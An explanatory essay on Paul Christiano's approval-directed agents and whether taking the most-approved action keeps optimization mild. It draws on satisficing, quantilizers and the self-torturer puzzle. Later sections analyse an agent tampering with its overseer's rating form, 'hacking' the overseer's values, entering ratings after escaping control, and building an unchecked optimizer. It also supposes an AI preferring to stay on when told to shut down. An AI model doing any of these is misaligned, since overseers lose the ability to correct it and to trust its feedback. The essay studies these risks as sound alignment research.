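# Approval-directed agents and mild optimization: does choosing the most-approved step keep optimization low?

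## What an approval-directed agent is and what mild optimization means

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that predicts how highly a particular person, its overseer, would rate each available action, and then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the design in December 2014, in an essay preserved on the wiki Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. He offered it as an alternative to the usual picture of an advanced AI system, which has a goal and does whatever it predicts will achieve it.

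Much of the worry about goal-driven systems is that a capable enough system, given a modest task, might go to extraordinary lengths to make success slightly more certain. Mild optimization means doing a task well enough and then stopping. It is disputed whether an approval-directed agent optimizes mildly, because it maximizes approval at each step and a long task has many steps. The question still matters in practice. Researchers have trained agents on an overseer's approval, as in *MONA* (2025), and Steven Byrnes argued in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) that the idea is worth keeping even without the training schemes Christiano built around it.

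### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano explains the rule through two characters, a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. Write s for the situation, a for an action, and M(s, a) for Hugh's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Arthur then chooses

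a* = argmax over a of E[M(s, a)]

where E is the average over everything Arthur is unsure of, and "argmax" means the action at which that average is largest. In the easiest implementation Christiano could imagine, Arthur has a question-answering system that puts probabilities on sentences. For each action in turn Arthur asks what number Hugh would give after a few hours' thought, supposing he understood the situation, and it keeps the action with the highest expected answer.

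An outcome-directed agent instead has a utility function U defined over results in the world, and it picks the course of action with the highest expected U. People's opinions of a course of action affect the agent's choice only if they would change the result.

The task of painting one car pink, an example from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, illustrates the difference. The outcome-directed agent has a utility function U that equals 1 if the car ends up pink and 0 if it does not, so it compares whole plans by their probability of producing a pink car. Phoning a body shop scores well, but booking three, in case two of them close, scores slightly better. Posting a guard on the garage or making sure that the owner cannot cancel the order also raises the score, and U has no penalty for any of these extra measures.

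Arthur, with the same errand, lists things it could do next: look up body shops, order paint, ask Hugh which shade of pink he wants, or hire a guard. It predicts how Hugh would rate each one. Hugh would presumably rate the question about the shade high and the guard low, so Arthur asks about the shade, then uses the answer to draw up a new list. Arthur never ranks its options by how likely they are to produce a pink car. If the car turns pink, it is because Hugh's ratings were highest for steps that led there. Once the paint is dry, Hugh would presumably rate "stop" above every other option.

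Arthur's behavior therefore depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. Christiano's basic advice is that Hugh should rate action a above action b if he expects a to have better consequences, but he shows that a careless version of this can go wrong. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge or take a detour. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur risks a disaster to avoid a detour. Hugh could fix this by rewarding only what was sensible given what Arthur knew, or by penalizing a wrong crossing severely and excess caution only slightly. Under the second fix, if the detour is rated 0.995 whether or not the bridge would hold, it beats crossing at 0.99, and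 Arthur takes it. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. The second fix makes the ratings depend on the values of outcomes, which matters for what follows.

### The weaker of the two sets the limit

Arthur's actions get higher ratings than any other procedure could earn, but they need not be the best actions. If Arthur plays chess by this rule, it makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, whether or not they are. It won't play a sacrifice that wins in thirty moves if Hugh, after all his thinking, would still call it a blunder. It will also miss a good move that Hugh would approve of if it can't predict his approval. The quality of Arthur's decisions is therefore capped at the lower of Arthur's ability and Hugh's.

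Hugh would want such an assistant partly because he does not have to do the rating. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say, so Hugh can nominally oversee many agents while doing something else. The Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can also be a much better judge than the real one, with powerful computers, a staff of assistants, and more time to think about each decision than would ever be practical. He can judge very small decisions, such as how a chess program should explore the tree of possible moves, and leave the final move to follow from them. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and each one reflects careful thought, the whole can be far more capable than Hugh. Arthur can also help Hugh become a better overseer for Arthur's successor.

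It is unclear how much this loosens the limit. Byrnes imagines an AI system that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and has to evaluate a plan about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. A learned imitation of today's human supervisor would not know what the phrase means, so it could not usefully rate the plan. Christiano had given a partial answer in *Abstract approval-direction*, about a year after the original essay. In his example, an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To steer it well, the overseer only has to work out which box is the better bet given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think, not which box holds the diamond. The overseer therefore needs to know only what the AI knows. This is much easier than judging the whole future of the world, but it still assumes that someone can convey the AI's knowledge to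 the overseer, which is what makes the nanotechnology case hard. In 2014, Christiano listed the need for an extremely powerful overseer among his three biggest concerns and called himself cautiously optimistic.

Approval-directed agents do what the user would most approve of. In *Act-based agents*, Christiano groups them with agents that imitate what the user would tell them to do and agents that learn the user's narrow preferences about the next action. He calls all of these agents "act-based". They all work from what the user wants done in the near term. The later *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains this as what you would want to happen soon if you had a long time to think about it.

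### Mild optimization, low impact and satisficing

A mild optimizer asked to paint a car pink paints one car and stops, rather than covering galaxies in pink cars or working on the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Jessica Taylor and colleagues (2016) listed mild optimization among eight open problems in AI alignment. Informally, they wanted a system to "not try so hard": it should reach its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. They pointed out that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they had limited resources, and that nobody could rely on this as the systems improved. Game designers already limit optimization by hand when they restrict how many moves ahead a computer opponent searches, because their real aim, a challenging but enjoyable game, is hard to write down. But the field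 lacked a formal account of a system that optimizes only as much as it needs to, partly because there was no settled way to measure optimization.

Mildness is different from low impact. A low-impact agent, as Arbital's *Low impact* describes it, is designed to avoid large side effects in general. Asked to fill a cauldron, it would do so with as few side effects as possible. But such an agent may optimize as hard as it can to reduce its impact. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that must build a house while keeping its impact low. One proposed measure of impact compares the predicted state of the world if the system acts with the predicted state if it does nothing. A family living in the new house makes those two states differ, so the system can improve its score by building the house and then keeping the family out. A milder agent would stop reducing its impact once it was reasonably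 small, and would be less likely to find this flaw in the measure. Arbital treats the two properties as complements because mildness limits how hard the agent optimizes for any goal, including reducing side effects.

Satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for behaviour that aims at an acceptable level instead of an optimum, comes closer. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person looking for an apartment who stops at one that is good enough. There are two ways to apply this to a machine, and neither ensures mild optimization.

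Capping the utility doesn't limit how much effort the agent puts in. Let U be 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. The agent can never be quite certain that a car is pink, so it still has reason to go to absurd lengths. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of at least one pink car to a plan with a 0.999 probability, and it prefers a 0.99999 probability to both. If using more energy always raises the probability slightly, the agent prefers to use all the energy there is.

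The other way is to set a threshold on expected utility and accept any plan that meets it. Stuart Armstrong's example, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), is an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a threshold of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. This rule permits mild behaviour but doesn't require it. With a threshold of 0.95, a plan that gives a 0.99999999 chance of a pink car is as acceptable as one that gives 0.96, and the agent adopts whichever it considers first. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. If the first plan it considers is to make as many paperclips as physics allows, that plan meets the threshold. Building a second machine that maximizes, or rewriting itself as a maximizer, may also meet it. In Arbital's terms, satisficing is reflectively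 consistent, because a satisficer would accept a plan to build another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it would also accept a plan to build a maximizer. One proposed remedy is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a reference set of actions and so limits how far it narrows its choice.

### Where could the mildness come from?

Arthur takes the action Hugh would rate highest, with no threshold for a good enough rating and no random draw. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano defines an optimizer as a box that takes in a description of a function f and finds an input x for which f(x) is high. An approval-directed agent is built around such a box, with Hugh's rating as f. Christiano admits in *In defense of maximization* that the word "most" in "the action the user would most approve of" can be a bit unsettling. In *Possibility of act-based agents*,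 Issa Rice collects some readers' doubts, including the complaint that approval-maximization still takes whichever action "argmaxes some score".

If an approval-directed agent is mild, its mildness has to come from the function it maximizes and how far the maximization reaches, not from a weak search. To see how the function matters, suppose the car is booked in at a reliable shop, and putting a second shop on standby would raise the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. The outcome-directed agent books the second shop. Arthur books it only if Hugh would rate that above leaving things alone, and most people would find the extra booking silly. Arthur can therefore search thoroughly for the top-rated action and still leave things alone. But Hugh has also been advised to give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences. If he follows that advice strictly and counts a higher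 chance of a pink car as better, the standby booking gets the top rating, and Arthur makes the same excessive booking as the outcome-directed agent.

Reach is how much of the future an agent considers in a single choice. Arthur maximizes only the rating of the next action. An agent that maximized the total of all its future ratings would have reason to accept a poor rating now for better ones later, for instance by doing something that made Hugh easier to please. Christiano illustrates the range with a chess move in *Act-based agents*. A person can have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), keeping a bishop, winning the game, the respect a win would bring to the research team, and living a fulfilling life. Approval-direction is meant to stay near the narrow end of that range. Christiano concedes that it is not really clear which difference between the narrow and broad ends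 is the important one.

Whether an agent like this counts as "goal-directed" depends partly on how the term is defined. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah at first treated searching over actions for the one with the most "goodness" as sufficient for goal-direction, but withdrew the claim after a commenter objected that it would include approval-directed agents. Shah partly reversed this in a later exchange, no longer calling such agents "not goal-directed" but maintaining that an agent serving other agents' goals is still importantly different. Shah's more useful suggestion is to look at behaviour in new circumstances. A program that works out the best move in tic-tac-toe and a program that looks its moves up in a giant table play identically under the normal rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program adapts, while the second loses to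 any attentive opponent. Applied to Arthur, the test is whether we can predict its behaviour over a long task by assuming that it is pursuing some result.

One half of the question about mildness is whether a chain of top-rated steps amounts to pursuing an outcome, because the ratings already take that outcome into account. The other half concerns each step on its own. Approval is a proxy for good consequences, and Christiano notes that the two seem especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The highest-rated action may get its rating because Hugh would misunderstand it. Ryan Carey raised the same problem in a comment on *Act-based agents*. He said that the kinds of actions people ordinarily take may be safe enough, but an agent that optimizes over all possible actions, instead of sampling from ordinary ones, can still choose maxima that nobody foresaw.

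The two halves of the question can have different answers. Suppose Hugh never misjudges an action and rates every step by how much it raises the chance of a pink car. Arthur will then pursue the pink car as hard as any outcome-directed agent would, but without exploiting any mistakes, since Hugh makes none. Now suppose Hugh has no result in mind and is easily impressed. Arthur's steps may lead nowhere in particular, yet each may still be the one that best exploits how easily Hugh is impressed.

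## Why choosing approved actions was expected to be gentle

Christiano expected Hugh's ratings to keep Arthur's behavior reasonable, even though Arthur always takes the top-rated action. He gave his reasons in the 2014 essay and in shorter pieces that followed it. They come down to four premises:

1. Mistakes in the ratings are benign. A flawed overseer produces an agent that is useless or annoying, and rarely a hostile one.
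2. Acceptable behavior is easy to hit. Even a crude model of what people approve of rules out the disasters.
3. To rate an action, the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. Nobody has to judge the whole future.
4. Approved steps add up. If Hugh is coherent, a series of steps that he rates highly amounts to behavior he would approve of as a whole.

A long task depends especially on the steps adding up, and the 2014 essay gives that premise about a sentence.

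### Are mistakes in the ratings harmless?

Suppose Hugh is apathetic and barely looks at the actions he is rating. Christiano predicts that Arthur would then act halfheartedly rather than energetically pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh would soon notice the problem, unless he had deliberately approved of actions that hid it. Christiano thinks other mistakes would be similarly undramatic. Arthur would do nothing useful if it misunderstood Hugh in some straightforward way, and some of its intelligence would go to waste if it were smarter than Hugh expected.

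An outcome-directed agent with a mistake in its utility function U is more dangerous because it scores every plan by U, including plans for dealing with people who want to correct U. A corrected agent would do worse by the present U, so the agent has a reason to hide the mistake. Arthur has no such reason, because it chooses among its options by predicting how Hugh would rate each one, and Hugh would presumably give "let Hugh fix the rating system" a good rating.

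Christiano makes the same argument about mistakes in how an agent reasons. The designer of a goal-directed agent may have to settle on a decision theory (a formal account of which choices are rational), starting probabilities and a way of handling infinite stakes. The agent may then judge any proposed correction by the theory it already has. In *Abstract approval-direction*, preserved on Arbital, Christiano argues that Arthur needs only provisional versions of these. If Arthur's current decision theory recommends something recognizably repugnant, Hugh gives that action a low rating and Arthur does something else.

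The apathetic Hugh is a favorable example, though. His carelessness makes the ratings nearly equal, but Arthur still takes the highest-rated action. If Hugh gives almost everything 0.5 and gives 0.51 to whichever action has the most confident description, Arthur will choose that action every time. It is worse if Hugh mistakenly rates one harmful action above all the others, because a thorough search tends to find that action and Arthur then takes it.

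Christiano raises another exception, in which Hugh accidentally specifies some other rational overseer. That overseer will want to stay in charge and will approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh. Christiano thinks a failed attempt to specify Hugh is unlikely to specify a different intelligence as capable as Hugh. But his account of graceful failure relies on Hugh noticing and correcting mistakes, so the first bad actions have to be ones that Hugh can recognize and survive.

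### The crater argument

An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. Christiano builds on this in *Act-based agents*, also on Arbital. He argues that an agent whose interpretation of human preferences is wrong but close to the right one will still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which eventually leads it to the right behavior. He pictures the right behavior at the center of a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviors that all converge on it in the long run, so designers only have to start the agent somewhere in the crater.

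Christiano later made a similar argument about corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to accept correction. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he says that an agent with a distorted copy of the overseer's preferences will usually build successors that share its own preferences, so the distortion persists. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if it knows those preferences only roughly. Jeremy Gillen objects to the "basin of attraction" metaphor in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He sees it as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, understand its problems and design fixes. Corrigibility matters in this process because an agent without it would have incentives to interfere. On that reading, how reliably a flawed system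 gets corrected depends on how good the engineers are at finding faults.

Christiano reports in a comment on his own essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, objected to the crater argument. A system that learns to predict Hugh might generalize that Hugh approves of whatever maximizes expected utility, for some notion of utility. This could predict Hugh's ratings well on ordinary errands. But the learned values and decision theory would differ somewhat from Hugh's, and an action that kills Hugh might score extremely well by them. Arthur would then wrongly predict that Hugh approves and take the action.

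Christiano was "not impressed". The prediction that Hugh would endorse his own death is objectively bad, so the issue is how hard it is for a machine to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. People find the error comical. Christiano allows that this may be partly because we are humans predicting humans, but he still thinks it is easy to predict that people will not generally endorse actions that leave them dead. Today's language models routinely make easy predictions of this kind, which supports his view on this narrow point.

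Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about harder predictions in 2015, when they discussed a thought experiment of Christiano's. An AI is safe as long as it consults a person at important points, and most of those consultations are then replaced with predictions of what the person would say. Christiano claimed that, if the person behaves sensibly, the altered system will cause a catastrophe only if the original would have done so too or if it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong. In *My weak claim is that the*, a comment named after the opening words of the claim it answers, Yudkowsky (2015) replied that an error can be obvious to a person without being obvious to a good predictor. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red", which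 is reasonable given its evidence, but the person is astonished at how stupid the prediction seems.

There is far more evidence about how people judge being killed than about the tenth barrel. The barrels represent philosophical settings, such as a person's attitude to blackmail or to tiny chances of enormous payoffs, where past judgments may be little help in predicting the next one. The crater argument is therefore much better at ruling out crude disasters than disasters that depend on a novel question. Yudkowsky saw the barrels as a reason to keep asking real people.

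Ryan Carey's worry about unforeseen maxima would apply even if Arthur's model of Hugh were good nearly everywhere. If the model were badly wrong about Hugh's rating of one ordinary action in a million, an agent that copies ordinary actions would run into one of these errors about once in a million steps. An agent that scans a billion candidates at every choice, with the same error rate, would consider about a thousand misjudged actions each time, and it would pick one of them if that action had the highest predicted rating.

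The crater represents interpretations of human preferences, but Carey's objection is about actions. Even if an interpretation is close to the right one on average, the action that maximizes it can be far from anything Hugh would accept. Sampling from a known distribution over human actions, as a quantilizer does, would largely preserve the crater argument, but it would mean giving up the rule that Arthur takes the most-approved action.

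### Would the errors show up in time?

Christiano believed that experiments could settle much of this. In an exchange preserved on Arbital, he considers a user who says "paint all the cars pink". The AI treats the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user's judgment of a step depends partly on how much it helps get the cars painted and partly on its side effects. Christiano proposes having a person reject plans with huge side effects and letting the agent learn from the rejections. He says it is an empirical question which parts of this are hard to learn, and that he and Yudkowsky could at least agree to look at the evidence. He adds that hand-coded solutions have a poor record compared with learned ones.

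Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could test the disagreement before the "mission-critical stage", and described two ways the evidence might fail to settle it. If simple learning systems misbehaved, Christiano would say that more predictive power will fix the problem, and Yudkowsky would answer that the world may end before it does. If toy systems learned the concept perfectly, Yudkowsky would say that the test problems were just like the training problems. Christiano would reply that a superhuman system would generalize better across larger differences, and Yudkowsky would reply that nobody had tested that. Yudkowsky did not object to pursuing both approaches in parallel.

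Both of Christiano's premises about error depend on the outcome of this argument. An apathetic Hugh gets a harmless agent because he notices that something is wrong, and an agent in the crater ends up in the right place because it keeps asking. Neither safeguard helps with an action that looks fine until it is irreversible. Experiments with weak systems can show whether models learn to predict disapproval and how often they fail, but they provide less evidence about actions that no weak system could think of.

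### Rating an action instead of a future

In Christiano's two-box example, suppose Arthur's evidence makes box A 70% likely to hold the diamond. If Hugh has the same evidence, he rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, so Arthur chooses A. If Hugh knows where the diamond is, he rates the right box 1 and the other 0. Arthur doesn't know which box is which, so it expects a rating of 0.7 for A and still chooses A. If Hugh lacks the evidence, he rates both boxes 0.5, and Arthur can't use what it knows to choose between them. Hugh therefore needs to know at least as much as Arthur, but knowing more doesn't change Arthur's choice.

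Christiano contrasts rating a single action with asking someone how much they would like an entire possible future. That person would have to evaluate billions of years of events, in worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. They would probably need knowledge humanity lacks, and would have to become a radically different and wiser person along the way. People could begin to rate single actions against what the AI knows with existing AI systems as assistants, and engineers could then train an agent on those ratings.

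This helps the case for gentleness because many drastic steps look drastic when someone considers them individually. Christiano borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which an AI considers disassembling its user's brain to learn everything it contains. Almost any overseer would refuse. Hugh should approve only if the AI had earned extraordinary confidence and the situation was urgent enough, and Christiano thinks the AI should do it under those conditions. Similarly, an AI firmly told to shut down may believe it could help more by staying on, but it will shut down if Hugh rates shutting down highest. Christiano admits that all the caution here comes from Hugh. He suspects there is more to say about how a reasoner could responsibly doubt its own reasoning, and approval-direction leaves that question to the overseer.

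This advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. If Arthur can forecast an action's effects thirty years ahead, Hugh has to know the forecast too, and must again judge much of the future. In the example of the boxes, Hugh also knows that he wants the diamond. When an action trades one of his values against another, having the same evidence as Arthur does not tell him how to weigh them. Christiano also worried about how much an overseer can absorb. For training, the overseer has to reflect in the real world, perhaps over a week of work with AI assistants, and Christiano called it a big open question whether that would leave anyone well enough informed.

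### Do approved steps add up?

Christiano argued in 2014 that if Hugh is coherent and rates each step highly, he will approve of the behavior those steps make up, just as steps that each maximize some quantity will maximize it overall. He was defending the idea that Arthur's internal computations could follow Hugh's approval, but the argument applies equally to Arthur's actions in the world. Issa Rice describes an apparent safeguard, which is that Arthur searches over single actions rather than sequences, so it can reach a bad result only through a chain of actions that each receive high approval. Rice adds that this depends on what counts as a single action.

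The philosopher Warren Quinn described a chain of this kind in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000, and adjacent settings are too close for him to feel the difference. Once a week he may try all the settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then stay put or advance by one. Each advance earns him $10,000, and he can never go back. Every week he has the same good reason to advance. Yet the high settings are so painful that, as Quinn puts it in the 1994 reprint, he would gladly give up his fortune and return to 0.

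Suppose Hugh wears the device and Arthur turns the dial. At every setting, Hugh rates "advance" 0.6 and "stay" 0.5. After 1,000 weeks, a little over 19 years, Hugh has $10 million and is in agony. Arthur predicted every rating correctly and never exploited a misunderstanding. If Arthur had proposed going straight from setting 0 to setting 1,000, Hugh would have rated that close to 0.

The car-painting errand could go the same way. One more phone call to confirm the booking has no downside Hugh would notice and makes it very slightly more likely that the car ends up pink. If he approves each call for that reason, the agent eventually calls the body shop a thousand times. Mild optimization is supposed to exclude exactly this result, even though every step was modest.

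People often get into milder versions of this trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who interrupts work on an important memo to browse the web. No single second of browsing keeps them from finishing, but enough seconds do. It also discusses the philosopher John Broome's reading of the story of Abraham, in which neither sacrificing Isaac nor sparing him is better, and the two are not equally good either. Setting out for the mountain is then defensible, and so is turning back at its foot. But doing both is worse than never setting out, because Abraham has already damaged Isaac's trust. Abraham's preferences contain no loop, so avoiding loops isn't enough to ensure that a series of approved steps is good overall.

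### What coherence would have to mean

The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but he prefers 0 to 1000. Under standard choice theory, such a loop is irrational. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, explains that under this theory, leaving aside uncertainty and vagueness, if 1000 is worse than 0 and the early settings are better than 0, there must be a best setting in between. A rational person at that setting does not prefer the next one.

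Some invented numbers show how this works. Let each increment of current cost Hugh one unit of well-being, and let the nth payment be worth 100/n units, since money matters less to him the more he has. Write V(n) for his total at setting n:

V(n) = 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) − n

The tenth payment is worth 10 units and easily justifies the extra current. By about the hundredth, the payment is worth one unit and only just makes up for the extra current. V is then about 419. If Hugh continues to 1000, V falls to about −251, which is worse than never starting. For the individual steps to lead to the best setting, Hugh has to rate "advance" above "stay" exactly when V(n + 1) is greater than V(n). Arthur would then climb to a setting of around 100 and stop, with Hugh $1 million richer.

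Coherence in this sense requires Hugh to give weight to differences he cannot feel and to use the same V every week. Budolfson describes a case that shows how unnatural this is. Someone starts at the best setting, knows it, and gets a single chance to advance by one setting for $10,000. Accepting can still seem reasonable, because the money is substantial and the extra pain insignificant. An overseer who judges each step by its noticeable effects will reason this way at every setting.

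Coherence also has a drawback. If all of Hugh's ratings follow a single V, he has in effect given Arthur a quantity to maximize. Arthur's steps then add up to a result that matches Hugh's values, so that result is mild only if those values favor stopping.

Even if Hugh were perfectly coherent, there would still be a problem with Arthur's predictions. Yudkowsky imagined an important remark that a person would make in at least one round out of a hundred. In any single round, the best guess is that the person says nothing, but a hundred rounds without the remark would be catastrophic. Suppose Hugh has a 1% chance in each round of vetoing the next step with a rating of 0, and otherwise rates it 0.8. The expected rating is 0.792, so if "stop and ask Hugh" gets 0.7, Arthur carries on every time. Over a hundred independent rounds, there is about a 63% chance that the real Hugh would have objected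 at least once. Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that a good predictor would realize by the hundredth round that the remark was overdue. He thought a predictor with partial understanding might miss this, and that there might be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million rounds.

### Does it help to see the whole path?

Showing Hugh where the steps are leading before he rates them might not solve the problem, because Quinn's self-torturer already has this information. He can try all 1,001 settings every week, and he knows both the payments and that he would hate the final setting. He still prefers the next setting to the present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related case, in which a man trades computers in a circle, paying a dollar each time for one he likes slightly better, until he has his original computer and $97 of his $100. Philosophers have argued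 that in some versions of the case he loses money even if he correctly foresees every trade.

Hugh needs a way for the whole path to change how he rates a single step, and philosophers have suggested several. Michael Bratman holds that a rational planner settles on a plan and does not revise it in ways he will later regret. Hugh would then rate "advance" low at setting 15 because he had decided to stop there, even though he would otherwise prefer 16. Chrisoula Andreou proposes that people rank broad categories of outcomes, such as terrible and fantastic, as well as single options, and that rationality forbids ending up in a low category when a higher one is available. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think no fixed plan is necessary. In their view, the person writing the memo only has to decline the momentarily better option often enough to finish the memo.

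All of these let Hugh give the top rating to an option that he would not prefer if he compared it only with the next one. So an overseer who sees the whole path can escape the puzzle, but only if he rates each step as part of that path. Arthur's situation s therefore has to include how many similar steps Arthur has already taken and what Hugh meant to allow.

Budolfson doubts that the self-torturer could learn where to stop even from a preview. After a few minutes at setting 15, he still would not know what years of that pain are like, or how the pain would compare with wealth he has never had. Budolfson advises advancing until you can tell that you are past the best point, and then stopping. That is sensible if overshooting does little harm. For Hugh, it works when harm appears gradually, but fails when a long run of harmless steps ends in something he cannot reverse.

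### Staying mild

A way of making decisions is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it would choose to keep using it. Goal-directed agents usually have this stability, since an agent that wants X will generally get more of X by continuing to want it. Christiano thought in 2014 that an approval-directed agent inherits its stability, or instability, from the overseer. When the agent, Arthur, considers rewriting its own decision procedure, it predicts how the overseer, Hugh, would rate the change. Hugh can even approve replacing himself with a wiser overseer. Christiano counted this as an advantage, because it lets people correct early design mistakes.

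It also means that Arthur itself has no commitment to staying mild. "Build a strong optimizer to do this" could appear on its list of actions for the pink car, next to phoning a body shop. This might be quick and take little effort, as it would for a clever but lazy person who builds a machine to save work. On Arbital, *Mild optimization* rules this out as a mild solution however little work it takes, though building a second agent that is equally mild might be acceptable. Arthur would apply that distinction only if Hugh did. If Hugh rates building the optimizer highest, Arthur builds it, and what the optimizer does afterwards no longer depends on Hugh's approval.

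Hugh can easily refuse the blunt proposal, but optimization can also increase in small steps. A thermostat pushes part of the world toward a chosen temperature. A script that compares quotes from body shops does slightly more, and a program that books the cheapest one and follows up on late deliveries does more still. Hugh could approve each improvement because it is only slightly stronger than the last, and end up with a system he would have refused at the outset. To prevent this, he needs a stopping point, much as the self-torturer does, and he may not know where it should be.

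He may also have reasons to keep going. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) argues that a superintelligent system need not pursue goals, but expects that such systems will by default because it is economically efficient. Wei Dai replied in the comments that goal-directed agents are efficient "for free", and that competition may make the alternatives more like them. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and hoped to convince the people who matter of the danger. Shah also conceded that people might build such systems anyway, because they underestimate the risk or are in a race.

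## Whether the rating comes before, after or apart from the action

M(s, a) is Hugh's rating of an action in a situation, but that definition doesn't specify when he gives the rating, what he has seen by then, or whether he gives it at all. These details determine what Arthur can gain by interfering. Suppose Arthur could alter Hugh's rating form so that it records a 1 whatever Hugh types. Arthur could maximize "Hugh's approval" by predicting either what Hugh would have said beforehand or what the form will show tomorrow. In the first case, altering the form gains Arthur nothing, and Hugh would presumably have rated the idea close to 0. In the second, Arthur may expect a high rating for altering the form, because it would then show a 1.

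### Ratings that Hugh never gives, or gives in advance

Christiano's original rule uses a hypothetical rating. If this is the rating Hugh would have given before the action, nothing Arthur does to him afterwards can change it.

Christiano warned in the 2014 essay on Arbital that someone who reflected for a very long time might start to care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He preferred a few hours of thought because that leaves less time for strange ideas and is easier to predict. He also let the hypothetical Hugh use "the benefit of hindsight", so even in the original proposal it is unclear whether Hugh judges a forecast or a result.

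If nobody gives the rating, there is also no data to learn from. Hugh could instead rate each action before Arthur takes it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that sends its supervisor a text description of a proposed action, waits for a score, and only then acts. An action that would corrupt the scores can't raise its own score, because the supervisor has already given that score. Uesato and colleagues consider the scheme impractical because a person would have to attend to every step.

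Rating an action in advance does not remove the incentive to influence Hugh, because he still has to read the proposal. Christiano acknowledged on Arbital that an agent trained this way would favor actions that distort a person's judgment just by being looked at. He added that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

### Ratings entered later

The 2014 essay also has a version for an agent that can learn about approval only from examples. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of what it observes at each step T and of approval[T](a), the rating of action a at that step. It works as follows:

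1. At step T, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected approval[T].
2. The clock moves on, and Arthur records what it observes next.
3. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any step, including past steps and actions that Arthur did not take.
4. Arthur updates its model and repeats the process.

If Arthur is clever enough, it will realize that approval[T](a) means whatever Hugh eventually enters. Christiano still expected Arthur not to try to manipulate the entries. When a reader questioned this, Christiano gave an example in which action X raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates another action, Y, 0.1 higher than X.

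Suppose Hugh normally rates X 0.5 and Y 0.6, but after X he would give X 0.7 and Y 0.8. An agent that maximizes the rating its own action will receive compares 0.7 for doing X with 0.6 for doing Y, so it does X. Arthur compares ratings that Hugh would give both actions in the same situation. Whether Arthur expects Hugh's normal ratings or the ones he would give after X, Y's rating is 0.1 higher, so Arthur does Y. This works only if Hugh also rates actions that Arthur didn't take.

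Christiano notes a loophole in a parenthesis. Arthur's choice depends on its predictions about itself, because what Hugh enters later depends on what Arthur does now. He later discussed a case in which Arthur can either do nothing or "hack" Hugh, for instance by showing him an argument that would change his values. Some invented ratings show the problem:

| | Rating of doing nothing | Rating of hacking |
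|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after being hacked | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Let p be the probability Arthur gives to hacking Hugh. The expected rating of doing nothing is then 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p, and the expected rating of hacking is 0.1(1 − p) + p, so hacking is rated higher when p is above about 0.47. This makes Arthur's prediction self-fulfilling. Arthur leaves Hugh alone if it expects to, but if it expects to hack him, it predicts that a hacked Hugh will give the rating, which makes hacking the top-rated action.

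Retroactive ratings make this worse, because whoever controls the form later can enter ratings for today's actions, including Arthur, if it has escaped Hugh's control. Christiano said he would not want to use the protocol when the stakes were high. He suggested making each action too small to contain a whole takeover, and asking Hugh how he would rate an action if it had not happened, which makes the rating hypothetical again.

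### Rating a random few

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano combines hypothetical ratings with real ones. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%. It consults a person only if the coin lands heads, and the person may reply long after the decision. Whatever the result, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads.

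At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day needs about ten ratings a day, and the person can spend hours on each one. Christiano argues against reducing the probability to zero because overseers who never rate anything forget how, and a weak predictor needs examples.

The coin also addresses a common problem in machine learning, that a system may do well on its training examples and badly elsewhere. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano has people label a random subset of the system's decisions, chosen after it has made them. If the system can't predict which decisions will be chosen, the labeled ones can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behavior on the labeled decisions implies good behavior on the others.

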